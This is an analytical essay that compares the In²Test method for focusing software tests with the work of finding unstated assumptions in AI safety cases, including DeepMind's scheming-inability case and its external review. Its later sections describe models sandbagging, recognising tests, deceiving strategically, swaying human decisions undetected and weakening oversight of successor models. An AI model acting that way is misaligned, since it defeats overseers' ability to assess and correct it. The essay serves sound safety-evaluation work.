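- Three select classes with many inspection defects, counting either all of them, those of medium severity or those of low severity.
- One selects long classes.
- One selects classes with short methods.

The other six each combine one of the three defect rules with one of the two size rules. If two rules both select every defective class, their overlap must also contain every defective class. The six combinations therefore could not have failed once the five simple rules succeeded.

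Even the five are not independent evidence, because a class with many defects overall will usually have many of medium or low severity, and inspectors have more to find in a long class. When rules tend to succeed together like this, an overlap well above 5.6 can easily happen by chance.

It may be fairer to count measures instead of rules. In the first run, four measures indicated defective classes: many inspection defects, long classes, short methods and low complexity. In the second run, three of them kept the same direction and complexity reversed. If each measure had been equally likely to keep or reverse its direction, independently of the others, the chance of at least three keeping it would have been 31% (5 in 16).

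### Why complexity reversed

In the first run, the two defective classes had a complexity of 2, and the two clean ones had 5 and 44. In the second run, the defective class had a complexity of 3, and the clean ones had 2, 2 and 4. Testing the simplest classes first would therefore have prioritized the defective classes in the first run, but two clean classes in the second.

Elberzhager and colleagues suggest that the software was not yet very complex in the first run, so simple parts contained defects too. This does not fit the figures well, because the class with a complexity of 44 was in the first run and nothing in the second exceeded 4. Chance seems a likelier explanation, because the difference between "simple" and "complex" in the second run was only one or two paths through the code.

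Defects per line also varied between runs in how well it predicted where testers would find defects. It was a poor predictor in the first run, when the class with the highest density had only 37 lines and 6 inspection defects, and testers found no defects in it. It was much better in the second run.

The two runs may not have had the same context. Between them, an experienced inspector replaced one of the developers on the inspection team, and inspectors' experience is the factor that changes in the example of a changed context. Elberzhager and Münch (2011), in *Using Early Quality Assurance Metrics to Focus Testing Activities*, nevertheless treat the first run as a success "in the same context" and give the rule a count of 1 before the second run.

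The best evidence from JSeq is the record of the one assumption that the team applied in the first run, before anyone wrote the 118 rules. It assumed that many inspection defects mean more defects in testing. In the first run, it picked exactly the two defective classes out of four, which a random pair would do one time in six. In the second run, it picked two classes that included the defective one, which a random pair would do half the time. Random pairs would match both results one time in 12. This is mildly encouraging, and searching through more than a hundred other rules adds little to it.

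### The Vector study

Vector Informatik, a German company, makes embedded software, mainly for cars. It inspects all the source code it releases and had more than ten years of inspection and test data, so it was a much more realistic setting than JSeq. Elberzhager and colleagues chose 12 of its roughly 140 modules at random and used defect records going back to 2007.

The quality categories were useless here because, over several years, testers had found at least a minor problem in almost every module. Nearly any rule that skipped some modules would therefore miss a problem and fall into category 3. Elberzhager and colleagues instead ranked the modules under each of ten assumptions and measured what share of the test defects the top 3, 5, 8 and 10 modules contained.

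Of the 12 modules, the five with the most inspection defects held over 80% of the test defects. That is roughly twice the share they would hold if the defects were spread evenly (about 42%). The top eight held over 90%.

The top three modules held only about 30% of the test defects. The modules ranked fourth and fifth must therefore have contained about half, and the main result depends heavily on where those two modules ranked. When Elberzhager and colleagues scaled up the counts for modules that had been only partly inspected, the top three held about 80%.

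Ranking the modules by size did just as well, with about 80% in the three largest. Inspection defects may therefore have been mostly a stand-in for size, since a large module gives both inspectors and testers more to find. The study doesn't establish whether they were. If so, a team could count lines instead of analyzing inspection results.

Combining the two measures helped very little. The three modules with the most inspection defects and the three largest modules overlapped, giving four in total, which held 82% of the test defects. That is about two percentage points more than the three largest alone, and it required testing a fourth module. The claim that combinations work best therefore comes mainly from JSeq.

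Timing is another weakness. Elberzhager and colleagues had to collect the inspection data from many separate change requests, and had difficulty working out the order of events and which inspections related to which tests. The study shows that modules with many defects found in inspection also tended to have many found in testing, but it is weaker evidence that a manager could have used the inspection results in time to plan the tests.

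### How much testing the rules would have saved

In the original 2010 study of JSeq, Elberzhager, Eschbach and Münch report that the approach reduced testing effort by 6% to 34% at comparable quality. Elberzhager's doctoral thesis, *A systematic integration of inspection and testing processes for focusing testing activities* (2012), gives the same range and adds an efficiency improvement of 7% to 52%. The efficiency figure is largely the same result expressed differently, because finding the same defects in 66% of the time means finding about 52% more per hour.

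The time savings are hypothetical. Elberzhager and Münch explain that the developer tested all four classes, and the researchers then calculated how much effort each rule would have avoided. The rule that selected classes 2 and 3 would have saved only about 10% of the effort, although it skipped half the classes. Classes 2 and 3 contain about 86% of the code.

The 34% saving also comes from the best of the rules that turned out to miss no defects. A team choosing a rule in advance would not know which rule that was, and some of the others would have left all six defects in the program. The range shows a manager how much a good guess might save, without measuring the harm from a bad one.

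The DETECT study found possible savings of 8% to 23%, but with even less evidence to support them. Elberzhager and colleagues had planned to test individual classes and compare the results with those of the inspection, which had found 189 defects in 12 classes. The structure of the code made these tests too difficult to complete, and the ones the testers ran found no new defects. The study therefore does not show whether classes with many inspection defects also have more defects in testing.

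The two testers instead tried out the program as users would. They found seven functional defects, mostly in functions whose code nobody had inspected. Elberzhager and colleagues take this as a sign that testing should concentrate on uninspected parts. But the inspectors had covered the code for only one of the eight functions tested, so most of the defects would probably have been in the other seven anyway.

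The percentages cover only the time testers spent running the test cases, about three and a half hours, so a saving of 23% would be less than 50 minutes. The testers' total effort was about 14 hours, and the inspectors had spent about 24 hours looking for defects. Using the inspection results may be worthwhile for a team that already inspects its code, but these savings would not justify starting inspections.

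### What practitioners thought

In January 2012, Elberzhager and colleagues presented In²Test to 12 practitioners from small and medium-sized companies and asked them to rate statements about it as 0 (disagree), 1, or 2 (agree). The statement that using In²Test is a good idea averaged 1.83. Ease of use scored only 0.75, and the questions about intending to use it averaged 0.53.

Most of the practitioners either did no inspections or did them informally without collecting data, which explains much of the reluctance. Elberzhager and colleagues also suspect that the practitioners found the approach clear enough but thought it would be hard to build up the knowledge to use it. They developed the calibration procedure partly in response. The questionnaire measures first impressions, since the participants had only seen a presentation by people who wanted the method to succeed.

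### Later work

The 2014 comparison of scoring methods again found that inspection results are suitable for guiding tests and that a team has to evaluate its assumptions in each new context. Two of its three authors had developed In²Test, and the third, Danilo Assmann, had worked with them on the Vector study. *From assumptions to context-specific knowledge* (2012) applies the idea to other combinations of static quality assurance, which examines code without running it, and dynamic quality assurance, which runs it. Elberzhager and Bauer also developed an iterative procedure that uses rules and assumptions to choose between quality assurance strategies. The procedure builds on a method called InQA and also comes from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute where Elberzhager worked on In²Test.

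No independent group appears to have published a replication, and there is no sign of wide use in industry. In the published studies, no team chose its rules in advance, left the other code untested and then counted the defects that customers reported. In 2013, Elberzhager and colleagues still listed a "real application" among their next steps.

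## Finding the assumptions that an AI safety case leaves unstated

A team using In²Test chooses its assumptions deliberately, because it needs a rule for planning its tests. People writing an AI safety case often rely on assumptions without noticing, so someone has to search the finished argument for these assumptions before anyone can record or test them.

### A checklist to start from

Elberzhager and colleagues offered other software teams five assumptions as a starting point. The nearest equivalent for AI is a list of ten assumptions in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

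Three of the ten assumptions concern existing models, which evaluators can test directly with proxy tasks. The other seven concern models that a developer has not trained yet. For these models, evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, so that the developer can stop in time.

The table shows whether Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could justify each assumption. Where they give a single judgement for both kinds of harm, it appears in both columns.

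| Models | Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps, with help from experts | Much harder, because the model may notice threats that people miss |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones | Perhaps, if evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do | Unclear how |
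| Existing | Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps, if evaluators have more access than users | Unclear how |
| Future | Evaluators have considered every threat from the next models | Perhaps eventually, but not yet | Not feasible |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
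| Future | Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities fully | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | The precursors appear early enough for the developer to stop | Not at present | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Evaluators can forecast capabilities accurately | Not yet, because nobody has a track record | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

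Misuse looks easier to assess than harm from a model acting on its own, because evaluators only have to match human attackers. They can test a version of the model without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets a monitored service. To assess a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to find the limit of what it can do, and it might cause harm in a way that no person would try.

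Developers have since done more to justify their assumptions about misuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes studying more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years and asking experts what each stage cost the attackers. It also states the company's assumption that a low score on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry makes it less likely that the model could help an attacker. The company reasons that an attacker would need this kind of information, although it would not be enough. Barnett and Thiergart ask for this kind of justification because a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the same ability.

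The evidence about warning time is less comforting. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of Google DeepMind's 12 hard cyber challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro, one generation later, solved 11, which left the test little room to measure further improvement. Google DeepMind had prepared a harder set of 13, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, so the company could still tell that the model had room to improve.

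It has become harder to show that a test has elicited a model's full abilities. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart warned that a model might underperform on purpose. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* now describes Gemini models correctly recognising that they are being tested, which usually makes them act more safely. Acting more safely in a test is different from hiding an ability, but both would require the model to recognise the test.

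Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, but few developers list them fully. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), raters gave one developer 50% for outlining its assumptions because its framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out.

The checklist is also incomplete, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. It is most useful for checking whether a model that fails a test really lacks the capability. It helps much less in judging whether a model that lacks the capability is safe to deploy, because it does not cover who will use the model, what tools it will have, or who would notice if something went wrong.

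### A published argument that a model could not scheme

In May 2025 Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. The harms they considered were sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people's decisions.

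In the first branch of the argument, Phuong and colleagues claimed that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of one's own deployment, and stealth is the ability to get around oversight. They supported the first requirement with expert opinion and the second with a comparison to human employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people.

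The second branch is about what the model can do. Phuong and colleagues claimed that it lacked at least one of the two abilities, and supported this with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If a model needs both abilities to scheme, one that lacks either does not pose this threat.

They were open about how much could be wrong. They listed several defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if they were true. Some were about oversight:

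- A model with superhuman skill at coding or hacking might cause harm that human reviewers don't understand.
- A model might act too fast for people to intervene.
- A model might have more chances to cause harm than a person does, and so need less stealth.
- People might supervise a model less closely than an employee, especially if it produces large volumes of code.
- Commercial pressure might lead the developer to weaken oversight.

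Others were about the tests. The tasks might be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do elsewhere. The human comparison scores came from very few people and were noisy. The model's low scores might reflect poor elicitation, sandbagging or awareness of being tested. Phuong and colleagues still expected the case to hold in the near future.

### What the reviewers could not find

In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. The method aims to leave no credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion.

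The reviewers had less contact with Google DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind clarified what the main claim meant before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. When they pooled their lists, they already had many of the points they later developed in detail. The reviewers with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety work spotted more. A developer with little time for review could get a lot from this step alone if it chose the readers well.

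The reviewers then looked for basic information they would expect in a safety case, but could not tell what decision the case supported. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the release. But Google's framework of September 2025 describes the thresholds for misalignment as illustrative and gives no criteria for accepting the risk, which suggests that the case was research.

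Phuong and colleagues also did not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind describes it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Phuong and colleagues also left unclear what "internal deployment" covered. It could mean use by Google DeepMind's own researchers or use across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The model could reach far more in the second case. They did not say which teams would use the model, for what purpose, or who would supervise it.

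The case was supposed to cover immediate successors of the model for about four months. The model card similarly assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, models developed before the next scheduled tests will not reach the critical capability level. Neither document gives a result or event that would end the case early. Barrett and colleagues point out that the company would spend those months trying to improve its models' ability to plan and to understand their surroundings, which is useful for both ordinary work and scheming.

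There is an unstated assumption behind each of these gaps. For example, someone who approves a model for all of Google based on this case assumes that an argument about oversight applies equally well to every team.

### Drawing the system

The reviewers also asked whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the language model together with its tools, memory and supervisors. They found no description of the system, so they drew one with eleven components. It includes the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts and stores memories, the language model, the tools it can use, and the monitors and logs that should catch misbehaviour.

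A reviewer can use a diagram like this to ask whether another component might supply an ability that the language model lacks. A prompt might contain details of the deployment that the model would otherwise have to discover, or the system's memory might build them up over many sessions. Software that breaks a task into small steps might produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious. In each case, the deployed system could be more aware or more stealthy than the tests suggest.

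Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and credit 10 of them to Google DeepMind. Five of the 10 new ones involve abilities, information or access that the rest of the system might supply, so looking there was probably the most productive part of the search. Phuong and colleagues had worried about whether the tests measured the model properly, but had paid less attention to whether they tested the right thing.

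The reviewers overstate this point when they say the tests covered only the language model. By their own account, the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a computer, with access to its own settings. Google DeepMind's later tests of Gemini 3 Pro also used software that helped the model plan. The real deployment would still have had different tools, memory and monitors.

The diagram also helps to settle a disagreement about logic. Barrett and colleagues object that the second branch shows only that one ability is missing, and recommend requiring evidence that both are missing. The original logic holds if a scheming model needs both abilities. But a model that is good at stealth and has no situational awareness could be dangerous if someone puts the missing information in its prompt. Showing that both abilities are missing would give some protection against a mistake in the first branch.

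### Looking for counter-examples

The stealth requirement depends on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". A general claim like this is easy to challenge because a single exception disproves it. Barrett and colleagues looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight and found two main examples.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a harmful change, and the usual checks let it through without anyone having to hide anything.

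Taken literally, the claim is false, but the examples are weaker evidence against what Phuong and colleagues seem to have meant. They were writing about sabotage, and both examples were accidents, which are weak evidence of how well oversight catches people who are trying to do harm. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Société Générale, a bank that the reviewers mention only in an appendix, may be a better example, because the trader in that case deliberately concealed what he was doing.

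The accidents still matter because, if a single bad change can pass review by mistake, a saboteur who makes a bad change look like a mistake might not need exceptional stealth. To keep the argument, Google DeepMind would have to replace the claim with a narrower one, such as that its own code review catches deliberate sabotage by all but the most skilled engineers. The company could test that by having engineers plant harmless faults and counting how many the reviewers catch, and the narrower claim could fail, like a selection rule in In²Test.

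### Moderate and weak support

Barrett and colleagues also asked how strongly the test results supported the claims. Their approach compares how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(results if the claim is true) ÷ P(results if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the results neither support nor undermine the claim, and higher ratios mean stronger support. The reviewers did not calculate ratios, because the inputs would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they chose from five verbal ratings, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

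For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the ability on these tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the ability that would matter in deployment.

The same test results can support a narrow claim much more strongly than a broad one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model without an ability has a 90% chance of failing the tests, and a model that reliably shows the ability on such tasks has a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio for the narrow claim is then 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. A third model, which has the ability only when it can use the company's memory and tools, might have a 75% chance of failing because the tests leave those out. Against that possibility, the ratio is only 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, so a failure barely helps the developer rule it out.

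The number of tests also overstated the evidence. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one skill, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model without that skill would fail all nine, much as the rules in the JSeq study tended to succeed together. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. A model could have scored low on others for reasons unrelated to stealth, such as poor planning.

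These ratings are informed opinions, and another team might have rated the evidence differently. The two reviewers found that rating the evidence made them examine it from several angles, but that the ratings themselves were not directly useful. The exercise seems worthwhile as a way of finding assumptions, because a reviewer has to think of reasons why a capable model might fail in order to say how likely it would be to do so.

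### Arguing the opposite

The reviewers' last technique was to write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases.

One objection in the counter-case concerns the tests meant to show that the model can't deceive its overseers. A model that could deceive them might fail these tests on purpose, a doubt that Phuong and colleagues listed without ruling it out. A broader objection is that behavioural tests alone could never give enough assurance, because safety-critical industries typically want the chance of a severe failure to be around one in a billion. That may be right, but it would count against any safety case based mainly on tests, so it is little help in judging the quality of this one.

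The counter-case about human oversight is more specific. Google DeepMind's own tests found that models could sway people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Reviewers get tired, trust a system that has worked well before, and cannot read everything a fast model produces. If the company also uses AI to write the monitoring software, a misaligned model might weaken the oversight of its successors.

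Phuong and colleagues presented an inability argument, which is meant to hold without safeguards. But they assumed good human supervision when deciding how stealthy a model would have to be to cause harm. If supervision is poor, a much less stealthy model could cause harm. In an early note, the reviewers described this as confusion between an inability argument and a control argument, but they did not develop the point. It deserved more attention, because if the company cut back its supervision, the model could become dangerous without gaining any ability.

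The remaining counter-case is about the company. Its premise, which Feakins and colleagues share, is that testing a finished product is not enough. The conclusion also depends on the company deploying the version it tested, protecting its testing software from interference, and maintaining its standards under commercial pressure. A list of the model's capabilities would not include any of these conditions.

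Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro shows how a developer can state an assumption of this kind. The company ran its stealth and awareness tests on an earlier version of the model. It expected the final version to perform similarly because its other checks had found no material change in capability. With this reasoning stated, a reader can ask whether those checks would have detected a change in stealth.

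### Google DeepMind's side

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Barrett and colleagues praise the original case for its clear main claim and argument, its thoughtful tests, and the company's decision to publish those tests. They say it is more explicit about its possible defeaters than most public safety arguments for frontier models, and they attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

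The reviewers also judged the case as if it supported a deployment decision, and deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. This is a good way to find hidden assumptions, but it can make an exploratory paper look worse than it is. In November 2025, Google DeepMind still called this approach to misalignment "nascent" and attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges, which was broadly similar to the earlier models' results.

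The same report shows the company's experts using the inability argument to judge how much a worrying result mattered, which makes the argument harder to dismiss as mere research. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. If the argument's assumptions are false, that conclusion loses its main support.

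Google's framework update of 17 April 2026, dated ten days before the review, addresses some of the same problems. Under the new version, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from models that reach a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, taking account of high-risk uses inside the company. The threshold refers to getting around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds easier than matching the stealthiest humans. That makes the threshold a more cautious starting point, and it relies less on the comparison with employees.

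### What software can find

Reading an argument this closely takes time, and researchers have tried to automate part of the work for software projects. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, searched the comments in nine frameworks for "assume" and related words. They found 3,084 assumptions, including 1,460 in TensorFlow and 8 in Keras.

TensorFlow's code relied on the unstated assumption that any tensor, its basic unit of data, could be copied from one device to another. This was false for some kinds of data, and users who didn't know about the assumption ran into system failures. One of the resulting reports took more than nine months and 17 people to close.

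Yang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub*, automated the search for assumptions with a tool called Assumption Miner. They checked 2,066 of its keyword matches in TensorFlow and Keras and found that 1,961, or about 95%, were real assumptions. The errors arose mostly because programmers sometimes use "assume" in the name of a variable or function. The 95% figure measures the search's precision, not its recall, so the search may have missed many assumptions.

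The tool also uses a trained language model to flag sentences that may contain an assumption without using the word, such as those expressing guesses, opinions or expectations. The model classified about 95% of its test sentences correctly. In *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions*, a small model trained for the task scored an F-measure of 0.96, against 0.89 for the best general-purpose chatbot. The chatbots dated from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

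A similar tool might be useful on a safety case. It could flag the "should" in Google's reason for accepting a model below every threshold, because the word often marks an expectation. But Yang, Ma and colleagues excluded implicit assumptions from their tool's scope, including those that exist only in people's heads. The eight assumptions in Keras therefore don't show that its developers made few assumptions. In one case, people assumed that a version of Keras would work with an older version of TensorFlow. They didn't realise that a function had changed, and their programs failed.

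The same limit applies to the Google DeepMind case. A search for written assumptions would find the defeaters that Phuong and colleagues had already listed, but it would not reveal that they had left "internal deployment" undefined or that the deployed system might supply an ability the model lacked.

Language models can suggest doubts about a safety argument, called defeaters, that nobody has written down. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, used them to propose defeaters for the safety arguments of two systems. The models found known defeaters and plausible ones that the analysts had not foreseen. Someone still has to decide which suggestions matter, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge their quality.

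In a safety case about scheming, a developer who asks a model to find weaknesses in the argument that the same model is safe has to assume that it will not leave out the most important ones. It would be safer to use a different model and to have people read the case independently before they see the model's list of weaknesses.

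## Writing an assumption into the safety argument

In²Test had to introduce its own record for assumptions, whereas the notations safety engineers use to write safety arguments already include elements for them. Anyone who wants to apply the In²Test practice to AI should therefore ask what it adds to those notations.

### Assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, maintains the notation's definitions in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

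In a GSN diagram, a goal states a claim, a solution points to a piece of evidence, and a strategy explains how lower claims support a higher one. Three other elements record what a claim or strategy depends on. The examples below involve an invented model that solved three of forty capture-the-flag exercises.

| Element | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Information that defines or limits the scope of a claim | The model had a web browser |
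| Assumption | An "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | The exercises demand the same skills as a real attack |
| Justification | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | A computer can mark the exercises reliably |

An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim or strategy it is attached to, so the writer states it only once. If the assumption turns out to be false, a reader can start at that claim or strategy and follow the lines upwards to see what else has lost support.

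Writers do mix these elements up. SCSC gives the example of a context box stating that a system has no common-mode failures, meaning no single cause can disable several components at once. That statement could be false, so it should be recorded as an assumption.

SCSC advises a writer who runs out of evidence to look for more and, if there is none, to weaken the lowest claim until the existing evidence supports it, rather than add an assumption. Every claim above it may then need weakening too. A developer who followed this advice would weaken "the model lacks the capability" to something like "the model solved few of these exercises with a browser", which is a poor basis for deploying the model. Developers who keep the stronger claim need an assumption to bridge the gap between it and the evidence.

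### Side claims, theories and defeaters

The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. An assumption in CAE is often written as a side claim, or side-warrant, an extra statement that a step in the argument depends on.

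Side claims can repair the argument about novel cyber attacks that Feakins and colleagues criticised for going straight from a claim to evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expand this argument with hypothetical details. In their version, the developer will need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three lower claims cover monitoring, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency procedure. The times for these activities add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends, so they state that condition as a side claim.

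The evidence that the developer has successfully tested its emergency procedure also has a side claim attached, that the test was representative of real conditions. Someone could challenge that claim with evidence that staff don't follow the procedure under pressure.

The last and boldest step is to infer that an attack that uses AI won't cause more than $1 billion of losses within seven days of its detection, because no novel attack has done so in the past. Once someone writes this inference down, it is easy to see that it is flawed, since the past attackers didn't have the AI system in question.

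Writers often leave out side claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* omits many of its own for brevity, with a warning that a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, are stricter and want every step eventually to be deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower claims and the side claim are. In one of their examples, a test process is sound if the testers ran the actual software, followed a sound procedure and had a sound way of judging the results. This follows only with the side claim that nothing else could make the process unsound, and that claim needs its own evidence. GSN lets a writer stop at an assumption, whereas Assurance 2.0 treats an unsupported side claim as unfinished work. While the case is incomplete, the writer can insert a side claim that reads "something missing here".

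Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend developing general arguments of this kind separately, as "theories" that other safety cases can reuse. For example, a theory of proxy testing could list everything a developer has to show before treating a model's failure on a test as evidence of inability. Developers would not have to rediscover the same assumptions for each safety case, and reviewers could notice when one was missing.

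Doubts about an argument go into it as defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types in their 2025 paper, which would look like this for the forty exercises:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that a non-expert has used the model to break into a company.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the marking software was faulty.
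- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The score may be correct, but the exercises may demand different skills from a real attack.

An undercutting defeater is often the denial of a side claim, so a reviewer who thinks of such a defeater may have found an unwritten assumption.

### A part designed for an unknown car

A notation can record an assumption without specifying who has to check it. The car industry has had to decide who does, because suppliers often design chips and software without knowing which vehicle will use them.

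ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what the part will have to do, which safety requirements it must meet and what the rest of the vehicle will provide, then designs the part to fit those assumptions. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will shut the system down safely within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding.

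The supplier hands these assumptions over with the part. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must confirm that they hold in its own design. If its shutdown circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the integrator can install a faster one, ask the supplier to change the chip, or show that the vehicle is safe anyway. Until it does one of these, it cannot rely on the supplier's safety argument.

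### What an AI developer would ask of its customers

A general-purpose model is nearly always out of context in this sense, because its developer sells the same model to hospitals and games studios. The developer could state its assumptions about how the model will be used, and each company that deploys the model could confirm them.

GSN already has ways of recording this. Adelard notes that a GSN assumption can mark a matter that another party will deal with. SCSC also defines an extension for dividing an argument into modules, which could belong to different companies. Any claim that a module offers to other modules must be published with the assumptions behind it, including those inherited from higher up. A "contract" then records how one module's claim supports another's and can include an argument that their contexts are consistent.

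In the capture-the-flag example, the division of labour might look like this:

| Developer's assumption | Can the customer confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The model will have a browser but no specialised hacking tools | Yes, by checking its own system |
| Nobody will train the model further | Yes, if the customer controls who can do so |
| The exercises demand the same skills as a real attack | No, because the customer knows less about the tests than the developer does |

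The car industry's approach therefore helps with context factors, because customers can confirm how they will use the model. It helps much less with the inference that a model failing the tests lacks the capability, since customers can't confirm whether the developer's tests were good.

There are also fewer safeguards against a careless or dishonest answer. A carmaker employs safety engineers and is responsible for the finished vehicle, but a two-person company renting access to a model may never read the assumptions, and a customer who intends to misuse the model will confirm any assumption. To guard against misuse, the developer should rely only on restrictions it can enforce, such as blocking further training on its own service.

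If the developer publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, even this option disappears. Users can then add tools and train the model further without telling anyone. The developer would do better to test the model with extra tools and training than to assume that nobody will use them.

### The argument missing from an aviation standard

Aviation offers a precedent for recovering assumptions that a whole industry has left unstated. Software makers get approval for use on commercial aircraft mainly by complying with the standard DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B after about two decades. The standard sets objectives for developing and checking software but doesn't include an argument that software meeting them will be safe enough.

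C. Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA, set out to reconstruct that argument. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway started by asking which assumptions the guidance relies on and which claims it contains about test coverage analysis, which examines how thoroughly the tests exercise the software. Holloway continued the work in *Explicate ‘78* (2015) and, with Graydon, in a 2018 report of the same name for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

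The software team starts from requirements that other engineers have set for the aircraft system. Even without a full reconstruction, it is easy to see that the team is assuming these requirements are correct. If they are wrong, the team could meet every objective for its own work and still deliver dangerous software.

Researchers could also reconstruct the argument implied by an AI company's safety framework. For example, Google's rule that a model below every threshold poses acceptable risk implies an argument about what the company's tests can detect. Outsiders could then examine the assumptions without waiting for the company to publish them.

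A reconstruction may supply better reasons than the framework's writers had, so the company should confirm that it relies on those reasons. Aircraft have flown for decades with software approved in the way DO-178C sets out, which gives some reason to trust the standard's assumptions even if nobody has stated them all. No AI framework has a comparable record yet, because the frameworks are only a few years old and the models they cover keep changing.

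### What the In²Test record adds

The table compares each part of an In²Test record with its nearest equivalent in the safety notations.

| In²Test | GSN | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Assumption element | Side claim |
| Derivation | Optional, in a separate confidence argument | The evidence or theory behind the side claim |
| Context factors | Attached to claims and strategies, not to the assumption | In the wording of the claims |
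| Selection rule | None | None |
| Threshold | None | A threshold for accepting evidence |
| Significance count | None, but a reviewer can mark the assumption as defeated | None, but the case includes defeaters |
| Scope of validity | The context of the claim, without a record of results | The wording of the side claim, without a record of results |

Both notations record an assumption well, but neither requires the writer to say what result would count against it, give it a score, or state the range of contexts in which it has held. One GSN tool, described in *Syntax in YAML*, requires only text for each element.

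In core GSN, a writer can link a claim or strategy to an assumption, but cannot link the assumption to evidence or to a context of its own. An assumption that gains some support has to become an ordinary claim, so GSN has no equivalent of In²Test's evaluated assumption.

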